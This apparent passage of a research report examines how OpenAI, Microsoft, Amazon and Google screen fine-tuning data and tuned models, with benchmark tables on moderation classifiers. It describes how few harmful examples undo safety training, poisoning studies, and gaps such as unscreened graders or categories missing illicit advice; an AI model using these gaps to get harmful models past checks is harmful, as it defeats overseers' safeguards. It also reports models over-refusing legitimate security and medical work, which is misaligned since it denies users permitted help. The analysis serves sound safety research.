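| hate; threatening hate; threatening harassment; illicit advice; sexual content; sexual content involving minors; violence; self-harm intent; self-harm instructions | advice that violates OpenAI's policies; propaganda; sensitive data; highly sensitive data | general harassment; violent illicit advice; general self-harm; graphic violence |

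OpenAI defines the four categories in the middle column mostly by reference to its own policies. For example, "propaganda" means praise or assistance for an ideology that violates those policies, but the guides don't specify which ideologies do.

OpenAI blocks the model if "too many evaluated examples" in a category fail. These examples are the test cases OpenAI uses to evaluate the model, not the customer's data, though the wording resembles the message about training files. The pass thresholds are not public. The name of the test in customers' logs, "refusals_v3", suggests it measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests. An error message in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* refers to an evaluation "for category hate", so OpenAI apparently runs a separate test for each category.

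Customers learn much more from this check than from the data filter. OpenAI tells them which categories failed, and they can retrieve the results through the API. OpenAI also suggests using its published rules for model behaviour to find areas where more training data would help. Customers can usually tell from the job's log which check caused a failure. If the log shows that a new fine-tuned model was created before the failure, the training file had already passed the data filter.

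The checks continue after release. OpenAI said in *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024) that it continuously runs automated safety tests on tuned models and monitors how customers use them. At least in reinforcement fine-tuning, it also tests intermediate versions. When a customer pauses a job, OpenAI screens the saved model before making it available.

### The end of the service

The filter now applies to a shrinking group of customers, because OpenAI restricted new fine-tuning jobs on 7 May and again on 2 July 2026 and will stop allowing them on 6 January 2027. It is unclear whether customers can still create jobs on that last day. The retirement schedule rules it out, but an email from OpenAI that a customer quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* allows jobs "through" 6 January.

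Reinforcement fine-tuning was due to end sooner because it works only with o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026 along with its tuned versions. Image training works only with GPT-4o, and ordinary text training only with the GPT-4.1 family. The guides list no newer model for any of these methods, so customers of the self-service platform have not been able to tune OpenAI's strongest models.

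The main change since August 2026 is that the version of GPT-4o used in image training, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini now have a shutdown date. The schedule gave none in early August. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that all of them will leave the API on 14 January 2027. A model trained just before the January deadline may therefore work for little more than a week. That deadline had not moved by October, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). OpenAI has announced no change to the data filter for the final months.

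### What is stated, inferred and unknown

| Subject | Stated by OpenAI | Inferred from outside | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for text | In 2023, the Moderation API and a GPT-4-powered system | The filter flags examples that the public Moderation API passes | Which models it uses now, and how it combines them |
| Categories for text | Violations of the usage policies | Possibly wider than the Moderation API's 13 categories | The list of categories and their thresholds |
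| File-level rule for text | OpenAI blocks files with "too many" violating examples | It tolerates some flagged examples | The limit, and whether it is a number or a share |
| Differences between models | Nothing found | Newer models seem to have a stricter filter than GPT-3.5 Turbo | Whether this is deliberate |
| Images | OpenAI excludes people, faces, children and CAPTCHAs | It uses a classifier other than the public one | How many skipped images cause a job to fail |
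| Vague error messages | A poster writing as staff said they were meant to prevent abuse of image training | The same reason may apply to text | Whether OpenAI still has this policy |
| Reinforcement data | OpenAI screens training and test sets when a job starts | The filter may have no replies to score | The categories, and whether OpenAI screens the grader |
| Preference data | Nothing found | OpenAI probably screens it | Whether the filter treats the better and worse replies differently |
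| Finished model | OpenAI tests 13 categories, each with a pass threshold | The test measures refusals of harmful requests | The thresholds and the test questions |

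## What do Microsoft, Google, Amazon and other vendors disclose about theirs?

Microsoft describes its filter in more detail than the other vendors do, including what it checks, when it checks and what happens to a job that fails. Amazon discloses that automated tests can flag a tuning job for Anthropic's Claude, but it doesn't explain the tests. Google's guide to tuning its Gemini models doesn't mention screening the training data for harmful content, though Google may describe a filter elsewhere or run one without describing it. Nearly all of this comes from the vendors' own documents, and no outside group has confirmed it.

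### Microsoft's checks on the data

Microsoft calls the filter "RAI checks" in its error messages. It runs automatically while Microsoft imports the customer's data, before training. The whole job fails if the data contains content above the set severity in any of the filter's four harm categories, and Microsoft doesn't mention dropping flagged examples and training on the rest.

The filter is probably built from the same classifiers that Microsoft uses to block harmful content in live requests. Microsoft says it based its fine-tuning checks on that live system, which it describes as a set of neural classifiers. Both use the same category definitions.

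None of the four categories (violence, sex, hate and self-harm) matches OpenAI's category for illicit advice. A file that trained a model to give polite, practical help with tax fraud might contain none of the four, so it could pass. The check on the finished model covers the same categories, so it would probably miss the problem too. OpenAI's check on finished models, by contrast, includes illicit advice.

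Microsoft doesn't publish the severity level at which a job fails. If the threshold is low, a mild description of a street fight could stop a job, but if it is high, a file containing fairly graphic material could pass.

Microsoft also doesn't say how many examples, or what share of them, must exceed the level for a file to fail, so one appears to be enough. Its check on the finished model blocks the model only if harmful answers appear "above an acceptable rate", which Microsoft doesn't publish. A file could therefore fail because of one bad example in 1,000, while a model that gave one bad answer in 1,000 test conversations could pass.

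### Fixed thresholds

Microsoft sets the thresholds for Azure's fine-tuning checks in advance, and customers can't modify them. Customers can adjust the content filters on a deployed model, and some have Microsoft's approval to change them substantially, but these settings don't affect the fine-tuning checks.

This rule explains the failed job that Ayala reported in February 2025. Her organisation already had approval to modify its content filters, and she asked whether it could also modify the training checks. Nobody had answered in the thread, but the documented rule doesn't allow it. An organisation can have permission to run a model with relaxed filters but be unable to train that model on the same kind of material.

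A plausible reason for treating the two differently is that Microsoft can restore the filter on a deployed model at any time, but a filter setting can't undo the changes that training makes to the model's weights. Microsoft doesn't give this reason. When it announced fine-tuning for GPT-4, it said more generally that it wanted to stop "bad actors" from adapting powerful models for malicious purposes.

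### What Microsoft tells the customer

Microsoft's sample message names only the harm categories, but real messages have contained more. The one in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, from October 2024, had a heading for the harmful lines but no line numbers under it. Ayala's message, from four months later, also gave a count for violence and said the problem was in the validation file. It had a heading for sample line numbers too, but her post doesn't include the numbers, which she may have removed.

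The posts suggest that Microsoft has made its messages more specific, while OpenAI's message about text files gives no categories or counts. Two posts can't establish what every customer sees. Ayala's message also shows that Microsoft screens validation files, although its documentation refers only to training data.

Neither post shows a reliable way to check a file beforehand. The customer in the 2024 post had already cleaned the file with OpenAI's public classifier. The cleaning script defined a very strict threshold of 0.001 but never used it, so it removed only what the classifier flags at its normal settings. The post is therefore evidence that Microsoft's filter catches things OpenAI's classifier doesn't flag by default, though the classifier may not have scored those conversations near zero.

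Microsoft sells its own classifiers as a separate product, Azure AI Content Safety. If the fine-tuning filter uses similar models, scoring a file with that product should predict the filter's results better than OpenAI's classifier would. Customers would still have to guess the severity level the filter uses.

Microsoft's promise not to store training data in connection with its evaluations covers only copies made for the evaluation, so Microsoft may still keep a copy of the uploaded file.

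### Which Microsoft models the checks cover

The available description of these rules is an older, undated version of Microsoft's page, which is labelled a preview and names GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. It is still relevant because existing customers can keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

The page has since moved. OpenSkillIndex's *Agent-Skills microsoft-foundry-classic*, a third-party index of Microsoft's documentation, lists it under Foundry (classic), the older version of Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. The index's short description of the page refers to safety evaluation for "Foundry models", which suggests a wider scope than three GPT models but doesn't establish which models the current rules cover.

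Microsoft now offers fine-tuning for several models that aren't listed on the older page, including o4-mini. By July 2025, it offered preference fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions. Microsoft has probably kept the checks for these newer models, but the older page isn't enough to confirm that.

Microsoft suggests preference fine-tuning for matching a customer's safety requirements, among other uses, and a file made for that purpose may include harmful replies as examples to avoid. If one severe passage is enough to fail a job, those replies would block a file meant to make the model safer. The older page doesn't address this problem, which Microsoft could avoid by scoring only the preferred replies or by using a higher threshold for the others.

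Neither the older page nor OpenAI's documentation states whether anyone screens the graders used in reinforcement fine-tuning. In April 2026 Microsoft began letting customers use GPT-4.1 models as graders, and a customer could instruct such a grader to reward harmful answers even if every prompt is harmless.

### Open-weight models on Microsoft's platform

Microsoft also lets customers tune models whose weights are public, such as Mistral's Ministral-3B. Microsoft says newly added open models are available only in the new version of Foundry, while the safety page is filed under the classic version. Microsoft does not appear to have said whether it screens the training data for these models.

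Microsoft has less reason to filter data to protect these models' safety training, since anyone can tune the public weights without a filter. But it still has reason to keep illegal or abusive material off its systems.

### Amazon

Amazon's Bedrock service hosts models from several companies, but its clearest disclosure about training data covers only Anthropic's models. It is an error message, listed in AWS's troubleshooting guide, that tells customers to contact support when a job includes materials "potentially inconsistent" with Anthropic's licence terms.

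The AWS error message gives no harm categories, line numbers or threshold. It refers to the job's "materials" rather than a training file, so the tests may also cover other things the customer submitted. AWS lists the error in the same guide as ordinary data problems, such as files with too many tokens. This suggests that the tests run before training, though AWS doesn't say so directly.

Anthropic's policies also differ from Microsoft's four categories in that they are rules about what people may do with Claude, and the same text can be acceptable for one use and not for another. Scam emails could train a fraud detector or a scammer's assistant. The emails might be identical in the two files, so a test would need to look at the replies or the customer's stated purpose to tell the files apart. AWS doesn't disclose whether its tests do either.

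The word "potentially" suggests that AWS could overrule the tests, and AWS advises customers to contact support. Microsoft's sample message contains only an instruction to fix the data. There is no public record of how often AWS's support team reverses a decision.

Fine-tuning for Claude on Bedrock began with only Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic announced the feature in July 2024 and made it generally available that November. The troubleshooting guide is undated and doesn't name a model, so it's unclear which versions of Claude the error now applies to.

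Amazon also sells its own models, called Nova. Its responsible-use guide for Nova covers safety in general terms and, according to AWS, includes customisable content moderation settings for Nova Lite and Nova Pro. These settings appear to apply when the models are in use. No statement was found on whether Amazon screens the files that customers use to tune Nova.

AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* advises customers to set up alerts for sensitive information and jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) in their own training data. These alerts can protect a company from a careless employee or a contaminated dataset, but they don't protect anyone from a customer who wants a harmful model, because that customer can leave them off.

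### Amazon's checks on live use

Amazon publishes far more about how it monitors models in use than about how it screens training data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* covers the inputs people send to models and the outputs they get back, but doesn't mention training files. Bedrock may block an image request that appears to contain child sexual abuse material and may report it to the authorities.

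In an earlier version of the policy, AWS also says that its classifiers assign each text a type of harm and a level of confidence, and that it may run them on models customers have tuned in Bedrock. This could catch a harmful model that got past the tests on its training data, but only after someone has started using it. Because AWS says only that it "may" run the classifiers, customers can't assume that it always does.

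The policy has also become less uniform. AWS previously said that detection was fully automated, with no human review. The current version, which covers Anthropic's September 2026 model Claude Fable 5.1, allows AWS staff to review flagged traffic for that model and for Claude Fable 5. AWS keeps all traffic to these two models for up to 30 days, with a temporary exception for some large customers. These rules vary by model and concern live traffic, so customers can't infer from them how AWS treats training files.

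### Google

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* covers each step from choosing a model and uploading a file to testing the result, but includes no check for harmful content before or after training. Its sample code uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer model than any OpenAI offers for fine-tuning. The newest model in OpenAI's text fine-tuning service, which is closing, is GPT-4.1.

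The guide includes an optional evaluation that runs automatically after training, but its purpose differs from Microsoft's. The customer chooses the measures and can write the judge's instructions. Google's sample measures fluency. A customer could use the evaluation to test for harmful answers, but the guide doesn't require that before the model is used.

Google Cloud's *Tuning API* lists settings such as the base model, the data files, the number of passes over the data and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), but none that control moderation. If Google does screen training data, customers apparently can't adjust the filter through these settings.

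The best hint of per-example moderation is in the statistics that Google returns for a tuning job. They include the number of examples it dropped, the positions of some of them in the file, and the reason it dropped each of those. Google Cloud lists too many tokens, an invalid image and too many images as possible reasons. These are all problems of format or size, but the list ends with "etc.", so harmful content could be another reason.

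Google says the reason it gives a customer for dropping a training example must not include the example itself. A customer would have direct evidence of a filter if a dropped example had no formatting fault and the reason mentioned its content. No report of such a case has turned up.

Because the list of positions is only a sample, a customer who loses many examples may not learn which ones they were. A customer who didn't check the statistics could also miss the loss if the job otherwise finished normally. Microsoft's approach is harsher because the whole job fails, but the failure is obvious.

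Like Amazon, Google documents its checks on live use more fully than its checks on tuning data. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains how customers can set thresholds for blocking harmful responses from Gemini. Google also runs classifiers to detect abuse. Google Cloud says that if the classifiers find suspicious activity, it may log the customer's prompts and keep them for up to 30 days. Its descriptions of the thresholds and the classifiers don't mention tuning data.

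Google Cloud discloses that it stores the tuned model and a "transformed" version of the dataset in the region the customer chose for the job, although some of the computing may happen elsewhere in the US or EU. Google could screen the stored dataset again later with a better classifier, but there is no sign that it does.

### The vendors compared

The table compares the documented services and includes OpenAI's text filter for reference. It leaves out Nova and the open models in Foundry because there is nothing to enter for them. It also doesn't cover Mistral's own service, Cohere, Together AI, Fireworks or Tinker, the fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines. A service's absence from the table is not evidence that it leaves uploads unscreened, and "no statement found" doesn't mean that no filter exists.

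| Question | Microsoft (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4) | Amazon Bedrock (Claude) | Google (Gemini) | OpenAI (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the vendor screen? | Training data and, according to a customer's error message, validation data | The "materials" of a tuning job | No statement found on harmful content | Training data and, according to a customer, validation data |
| When? | During data import, before training | Not stated, probably before training | No statement found | Before training |
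| For which categories? | Violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, self-harm | Conflicts with Anthropic's terms | No statement found | Violations of its usage policies |
| At what threshold? | A fixed severity level, not published | Not stated | No statement found | "Too many" violating examples, limit not published |
| What happens to flagged data? | The job fails | The job gets an error | Google drops some examples, at least for format or size | OpenAI rejects the file |
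| What does the customer learn? | The harm categories, and in one reported case a count | That the job may conflict with Anthropic's terms | How many examples Google dropped, with reasons for some | That the file has too many violations |
| Can the customer change the setting? | No | No setting described | No setting in the tuning API | No setting described |
| How old is the information? | Undated older page, since moved | Undated | Undated, but recent enough to include Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2023 announcement and later customer reports |

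## How much harmful training data do the classifiers detect?

Published detection rates run from below 5% to nearly 100%, depending on the classifier, the kind of harm and the test. On openly harmful text, the best current guard models and LLM judges catch about 95% of examples, and OpenAI's public Moderation API catches about 70%. Nearly all of these figures come from tests on short chat messages that researchers wrote or selected. There is much less evidence about the vendors' own filters, because testing them requires uploading data known to be harmful, as researchers did with OpenAI's service in 2023 and 2024.

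### The 2023 experiment

The first public measurement came two months after OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took sets of 10, 50 and 100 examples from a public collection of attempts to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. Each example paired a harmful request with a harmful reply, which the researchers confirmed by hand. They uploaded each set to OpenAI and tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on it for five passes.

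To measure the effect of tuning, the researchers gave each model 330 new harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The original model got a 5 on 1.8% of its answers. After tuning, that share was 88.8% with 10 examples, 87.0% with 50 and 91.8% with 100. The job with 10 examples cost less than $0.20.

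Ten harmful examples did about as much damage as 100, so removing 90 of 100 might achieve little. But those 10 examples made up the whole file in this experiment, and they may do less damage when mixed with thousands of ordinary ones.

The researchers also ran the 100 harmful examples through three public classifiers, scoring the prompts and the replies separately:

| Classifier | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmful replies flagged |
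|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective API | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

Two of these tools, Detoxify and Perspective API, were poorly suited to detecting harmful training data. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialist fields, describes Detoxify as a classifier for toxic language such as insults, threats and obscenities. Perspective API, from the company Jigsaw, detects abusive language. Calm instructions for committing a crime may contain neither. OpenAI's classifier did not yet have its illicit categories.

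Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples its highest score for harm. This shows that a language model could recognise harmful examples that the public classifiers mostly missed. However, the comparison included no harmless examples, so it gives no false positive rate, and a judge that called everything harmful would have got the same result.

OpenAI's live filter didn't stop any of the files. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, it flagged none of the 100 examples, though customers can see only whether a job goes ahead. They suggested that the live filter might be much more conservative about flagging than the public classifier.

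The classifier's low detection rate can't by itself explain why the file was accepted. The public Moderation API flagged 21 of the 100 replies, so an equally sensitive live filter would have flagged at least a fifth of the file, which is above almost any sensible limit. Either the live filter was less sensitive than the public one, or OpenAI tolerated a very high share of flagged examples. If a whole file is harmful, a strict limit on that share can block it even when the classifier misses many of the examples.

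### A refusal in 2024

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, and there is some evidence that OpenAI's checks had become stricter a year later. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that OpenAI refused to tune GPT-4o on a file containing only harmful examples. They did not report which check was responsible, so it could have been the filter on the data or the test of the finished model.

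In their other blocked jobs, openly harmful questions and answers made up only 0.5% to 2% of the training examples, and the rest was ordinary text from books. OpenAI blocked the resulting versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini only after training, so the data filter had let the files through. It also blocked a version of GPT-4o mini trained on the book text alone, so a block on the finished model is weak evidence that anything detected the harmful examples.

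### Independent tests of current classifiers

Nobody outside the vendors can run the live filters directly, so the next best evidence is tests of classifiers that vendors could use. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a company that sells such classifiers, made the broadest comparison in *BELLS-O*. They tested 24 systems on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and 23 systems on 1,300 prompts with replies, of which 1,000 were harmful. The second test is closer to fine-tuning, because a model learns from the replies.

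The table shows a selection. Lakera Guard is a commercial filtering service, ShieldGemma is a small guard model from Google, and gpt-oss-120b is a general model from OpenAI with public weights. The Qwen3Guard results are for its strict mode.

| System | Type | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful pairs detected | Harmless pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation (OpenAI's Moderation API) | Trained classifier | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
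| Lakera Guard | Commercial filter | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Judge built for moderation | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model as judge | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% |
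| GPT-5.2 | General model as judge | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General model as judge | 64.6% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.0% |

The type of classifier matters less than the particular model. Guard models' detection rates range from 18% to 96%, and the best of them are about as good as the best judges. Knowing only that a vendor uses a guard model therefore doesn't tell you how well its filter works.

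The judges generally did better when they could read the reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the most, from 64.6% to 92.1%, while omni-moderation got slightly worse. Accuracy also depends on the instructions. In a separate trial on the prompts, GPT-5.2 was right 93.9% of the time when simply asked whether the text was harmful, but 86.1% of the time with a longer, policy-style instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead improved from 74.5% to 84.5% with the longer instruction. A vendor would have to test its own instruction with its own judge.

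Cost is unlikely to stop a vendor from using one of the better systems. Waibl and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 prompts with replies at about 1 cent for Qwen3Guard, when it processes many at once, and 95 cents for GPT-5.2. Long training examples would cost more to check.

The same products do worse in other comparisons. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.77 for OpenAI's classifier and 0.74 for Llama Guard on a mixture of public datasets, and finds both weaker on nuanced language. The paper's own classifier scored 0.89, but it was trained on the same mixture of data, which gives it an advantage.

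### Which kinds of harm they catch

A harmful training file often contains mainly one kind of harm, so a classifier's average detection rate across categories is a poor guide to how much of the file it will detect. Waibl and colleagues tested systems on 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories. The table gives the detection rates for four of the systems.

| Kind of harm | omni-moderation | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | gpt-oss-120b |
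|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 95% | 87% | 98% | 98% |
| Harm to minors | 95% | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Cyberattacks | 90% | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 88% | 77% | 100% | 99% |
| Self-harm | 87% | 64% | 91% | 93% |
| Other illegal activities | 84% | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| Hate speech | 76% | 42% | 85% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 68% | 80% | 100% | 92% |
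| Academic dishonesty, plagiarism and spam | 47% | 47% | 88% | 82% |
| Privacy violations | 46% | 69% | 93% | 98% |
| Scams and manipulation | 38% | 50% | 93% | 96% |

With only 100 prompts per category, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points either way, far smaller than the differences between the top and bottom rows for omni-moderation. Omni-moderation catches nearly all the openly violent prompts and those about harming children, most of those about cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and fewer than half of those about scams, privacy violations and academic dishonesty, which don't closely match any of its 13 categories. The two strongest systems catch at least 82% in every category except hate speech, where gpt-oss-120b catches 75%.

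If OpenAI's live filter had the same weaknesses, a file that trained a model to write scams would be less likely to be rejected than one about violence. But the file-level rule could make up for much of this. In a file of 100 scam examples, a 38% detection rate would produce about 38 flags, more than enough to reject the file. The same rate would be a serious problem if the file had only a few scam examples, or if the vendor dropped the 38 flagged examples and trained on the other 62.

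Some of the apparent misses are disagreements about what counts as harmful. One of the sexual prompts in *BELLS-O* asks how to avoid being recognised at an orgy. OpenAI defines its sexual category as content that is meant to arouse or that promotes sexual services, and this question fits neither description. A classifier that didn't flag it would be following OpenAI's definition but would be scored as missing a harmful prompt.

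OpenAI also reports weaker performance in some categories. The second-lowest AUPRC on public test data is 0.673, for instructions on self-harm, compared with 0.875 for violence and 0.872 for sexual content involving minors. These figures measure whether a text scores high in the correct category. Filtering training data is easier, because a flag in the wrong category still counts against the example.

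### Language and length

*BELLS-O* doesn't break down its content moderation results by language or length. OpenAI says omni-moderation improved on its predecessor across forty languages, but its document for developers gives no figures for any of them.

*LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper about a classifier for localised, multilingual text, tested the vendors' commercial filters on RabakBench, a multilingual test set. The F1 scores (out of 100) were low and varied a lot by category: 24.5 to 65.7 for Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, 24.6 to 71.2 for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, and 19.6 to 61.4 for OpenAI's Moderation API. Microsoft's result is the most relevant to training data because its fine-tuning filter is probably built from similar classifiers.

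The same paper has evidence that language alone doesn't explain these scores. OpenAI's F1 score for violence was 57.7 on the multilingual RabakBench, 39.1 on BeaverTails and 87.8 on SimpleSafetyTests. BeaverTails is in English, yet OpenAI's classifier did worse on it than on RabakBench, so the choice of test examples can evidently matter as much as the language.

For fine-tuning, the larger gap in these results is text length. The sample prompts in *BELLS-O* are mostly a sentence long, and the benchmark leaves out conversations in which the harm builds up over several turns. A classifier that catches 95% of short harmful prompts may catch far fewer harmful passages in the middle of a long training example, and these results don't measure how many.

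### Cleaning a training file with a classifier

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, used these classifiers to filter a training file before tuning. They mixed 1,000 ordinary dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples and filtered the file with either OpenAI's Moderation API or Llama Guard. They then tuned the open model Llama 3.1 8B on what remained and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

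The experiments used two collections of harmful examples. The first paired harmful questions with direct, harmful answers. The second came from Anthropic's tests of its own models and was milder than the first.

| Treatment | Compliance after direct harmful answers | Compliance after milder examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no tuning | 4% | 4% |
| Tuned without a filter | 98% | 16% |
| Filtered with OpenAI's Moderation API | 75% | 21% |
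| Filtered with Llama Guard | 7% | 11% |

Llama Guard almost eliminated the damage from the direct harmful answers, so it probably caught nearly all of them. OpenAI's classifier left in enough harmful data that the model still complied with three-quarters of the requests. In the milder collection, the model filtered with OpenAI's classifier did slightly worse than the one with no filter. The difference is probably random variation, but it also suggests that the filter removed little of the data that caused the damage.

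Hu and colleagues repeated the test of OpenAI's Moderation API with four other kinds of ordinary data, using direct harmful answers from the same collection. Without a filter, compliance was between 96% and 99% in all four cases. After filtering, it was 52% for maths problems, 87% for news articles, and 91% and 98% for two sets of science questions.

The filters had little effect on the tuned models' summarization scores in this experiment. The scores were 0.53 without a filter, 0.54 with OpenAI's classifier and 0.52 with Llama Guard. But everyday dialogues are easy to tell apart from harmful answers, and a file of medical or security data would be a harder test.

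The comparison warrants caution. The researchers were promoting their own filtering method, which reduced compliance to 1%, so they had less reason to find the best settings for the others. Llama Guard's result is also better than *BELLS-O* would suggest. If it had caught 82% of the harmful examples, as Llama Guard 4 did there, about 18 would have remained in the file. Either the examples in *GradShield* were easier to detect, or 18 harmful examples among 1,000 ordinary ones do much less damage than the 10 that made up Qi and colleagues' whole file.

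### Why chat benchmarks may not predict performance on training files

Harmful text is usually much rarer in real data than in *BELLS-O*, where 79% of the prompts are harmful. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a study of the social network Bluesky, collected 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million moderation labels, or about one label for every hundred posts. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for customers' training files.

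If 1% of the examples in a file of 10,000 were harmful, and omni-moderation performed as it did on the *BELLS-O* prompts, it would flag 74 of the 100 harmful examples and about 228 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Three-quarters of its flags would be mistakes, compared with 1% on the benchmark.

The false positive rates are also less certain than they look. For a classifier that flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, the researchers' 95% interval runs up to 1.3%. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 1.3%. Under a 1% limit on flagged examples, a classifier with the lower rate would pass nearly every large harmless file, while one with the higher rate would reject most of them.

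Waibl and colleagues also deliberately left out borderline cases. Their harmless prompts are everyday requests, and their harmful ones are meant to be unambiguous. A customer's file may consist mostly of borderline text, such as clinical notes on overdoses, and the false positive rate on such files is likely to be much higher.

Computer-generated test data can also inflate a classifier's score. Waibl and colleagues used a Mistral model to write part of their dataset, and in the first run a small Mistral model acting as a judge scored suspiciously high, at about 97%. When they paraphrased the generated examples, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. The researchers concluded that the judge had been detecting traces of the writing style it shared with the generator. Every harmful reply in the second test is also computer-generated, and the researchers checked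 only a fifth of them by hand.

The settings may differ as well. *Poly-Guard* (2025), another benchmark of guard models, notes that Azure's and Bedrock's filters don't give outsiders a confidence score, so researchers can test only their final verdicts. If Microsoft uses a different severity level for training files than for chat, a test of the public product will give the wrong detection rate for training files, even if the classifier is the same.

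All of these tests measure how well a classifier recognises openly harmful text. Fine-tuning on a file with no such text can also weaken a model's safety training, and a classifier with a perfect score on these tests would not prevent that.

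## Why is legitimate data in medicine, security and other fields rejected?

Legitimate data is rejected mainly because classifiers respond to a text's subject and wording, which usually don't reveal the customer's purpose. A toxicologist, for example, writes about the same drugs as a poisoner. Customers who build tools for sorting harmful text also have to include that text in their files. A specialist's file tends to be rejected as a whole because its examples share a vocabulary. Nobody has published how often vendors reject such files. The evidence consists of complaints on support forums, a few published studies, and tests of similar classifiers on other tasks.

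### Subject and purpose

Some of these rejections may not be classifier errors. OpenAI defines the violence category of its Moderation API as content that depicts "death, violence, or physical injury", with no exception for autopsy reports, trauma notes or war history. Its category for stated intent to self-harm covers anyone who says they intend to hurt themselves, so crisis line transcripts fit it. The sexual category, by contrast, exempts sex education and wellness. If the fine-tuning filter uses similar definitions, a classifier that is working as intended could reject a hospital's file.

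Other rejections happen because classifiers rely on wording. Broyde and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, tested this with pairs of computer-generated medical requests. The requests in each pair concerned the same condition and were about the same length, but only one was acceptable. A classifier built on a small general-purpose text model, without further training of that model, got 88.4% of the requests right. They then made a second set, banning telltale words such as "skip", "bypass" and "safely" from both requests in each pair, and accuracy fell to 80.1%. With an even smaller model, it fell from 81.4% to 71.6%, not far above the 68.4% of a method based only on word counts.

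An LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, still classified 89.5% of the second set correctly and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the acceptable requests, so the weakness is worse in small classifiers not trained for the field. The vendors' own classifiers may be better than the small ones in this test.

LLM judges are also sensitive to wording. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o called comments toxic when three public datasets labeled them non-toxic. In one dataset, the rate was 73% for comments with an offensive word and 8% for those without. In the other two, it was 36% against 7% and 49% against 6%. Some of the gap may come from the labels, because people disagree about whether comments with offensive words are toxic.

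Language models used as moderators can mistakenly flag text that contains no offensive words. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of such models, includes a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged it, but Gemma 2 9B did not.

For security, the best evidence is indirect, because it comes from chatbots refusing requests rather than from filters on training data. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from an American college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so all the requests were legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off a computer's weak points) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about reading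 logs.

The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But the presence of such words predicted which individual prompts would be refused barely better than guessing. A numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning predicted refusals much better. The models seem to react to how close a request is to the subject of attacks, which defenders can't avoid.

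Stating the purpose didn't help, as the models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation, such as membership of the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Adding a sentence about the customer's profession to every training example may therefore not satisfy a classifier. All three models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so the rates could be quite different for newer models and for filters.

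### Harmful text as the material to be sorted

In the undated forum thread *Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on hateful content*, an OpenAI customer describes wanting a model to write counterspeech, meaning replies that undermine hateful messages. Every example had a hateful message as the prompt and a reply opposing it. OpenAI rejected the file because too many examples were flagged for hate, and told the customer to remove them, which would have meant removing every example.

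The rejection suggests that the filter in use at the time also scored the prompts, because a filter that scored only the replies, with the prompts as context, would probably have accepted the data.

Filters on live requests also block legitimate work by researchers who use finished models to classify harmful content. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), Microsoft's Azure and Google filters blocked some of the posts that the models were supposed to judge, and the researchers counted each block as a "yes, harmful". *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) treated the model's own refusals the same way, after GPT-4o mini declined to classify 144 of 487 memes. This workaround doesn't help a customer whose training file is blocked, because the model they wanted is never trained.

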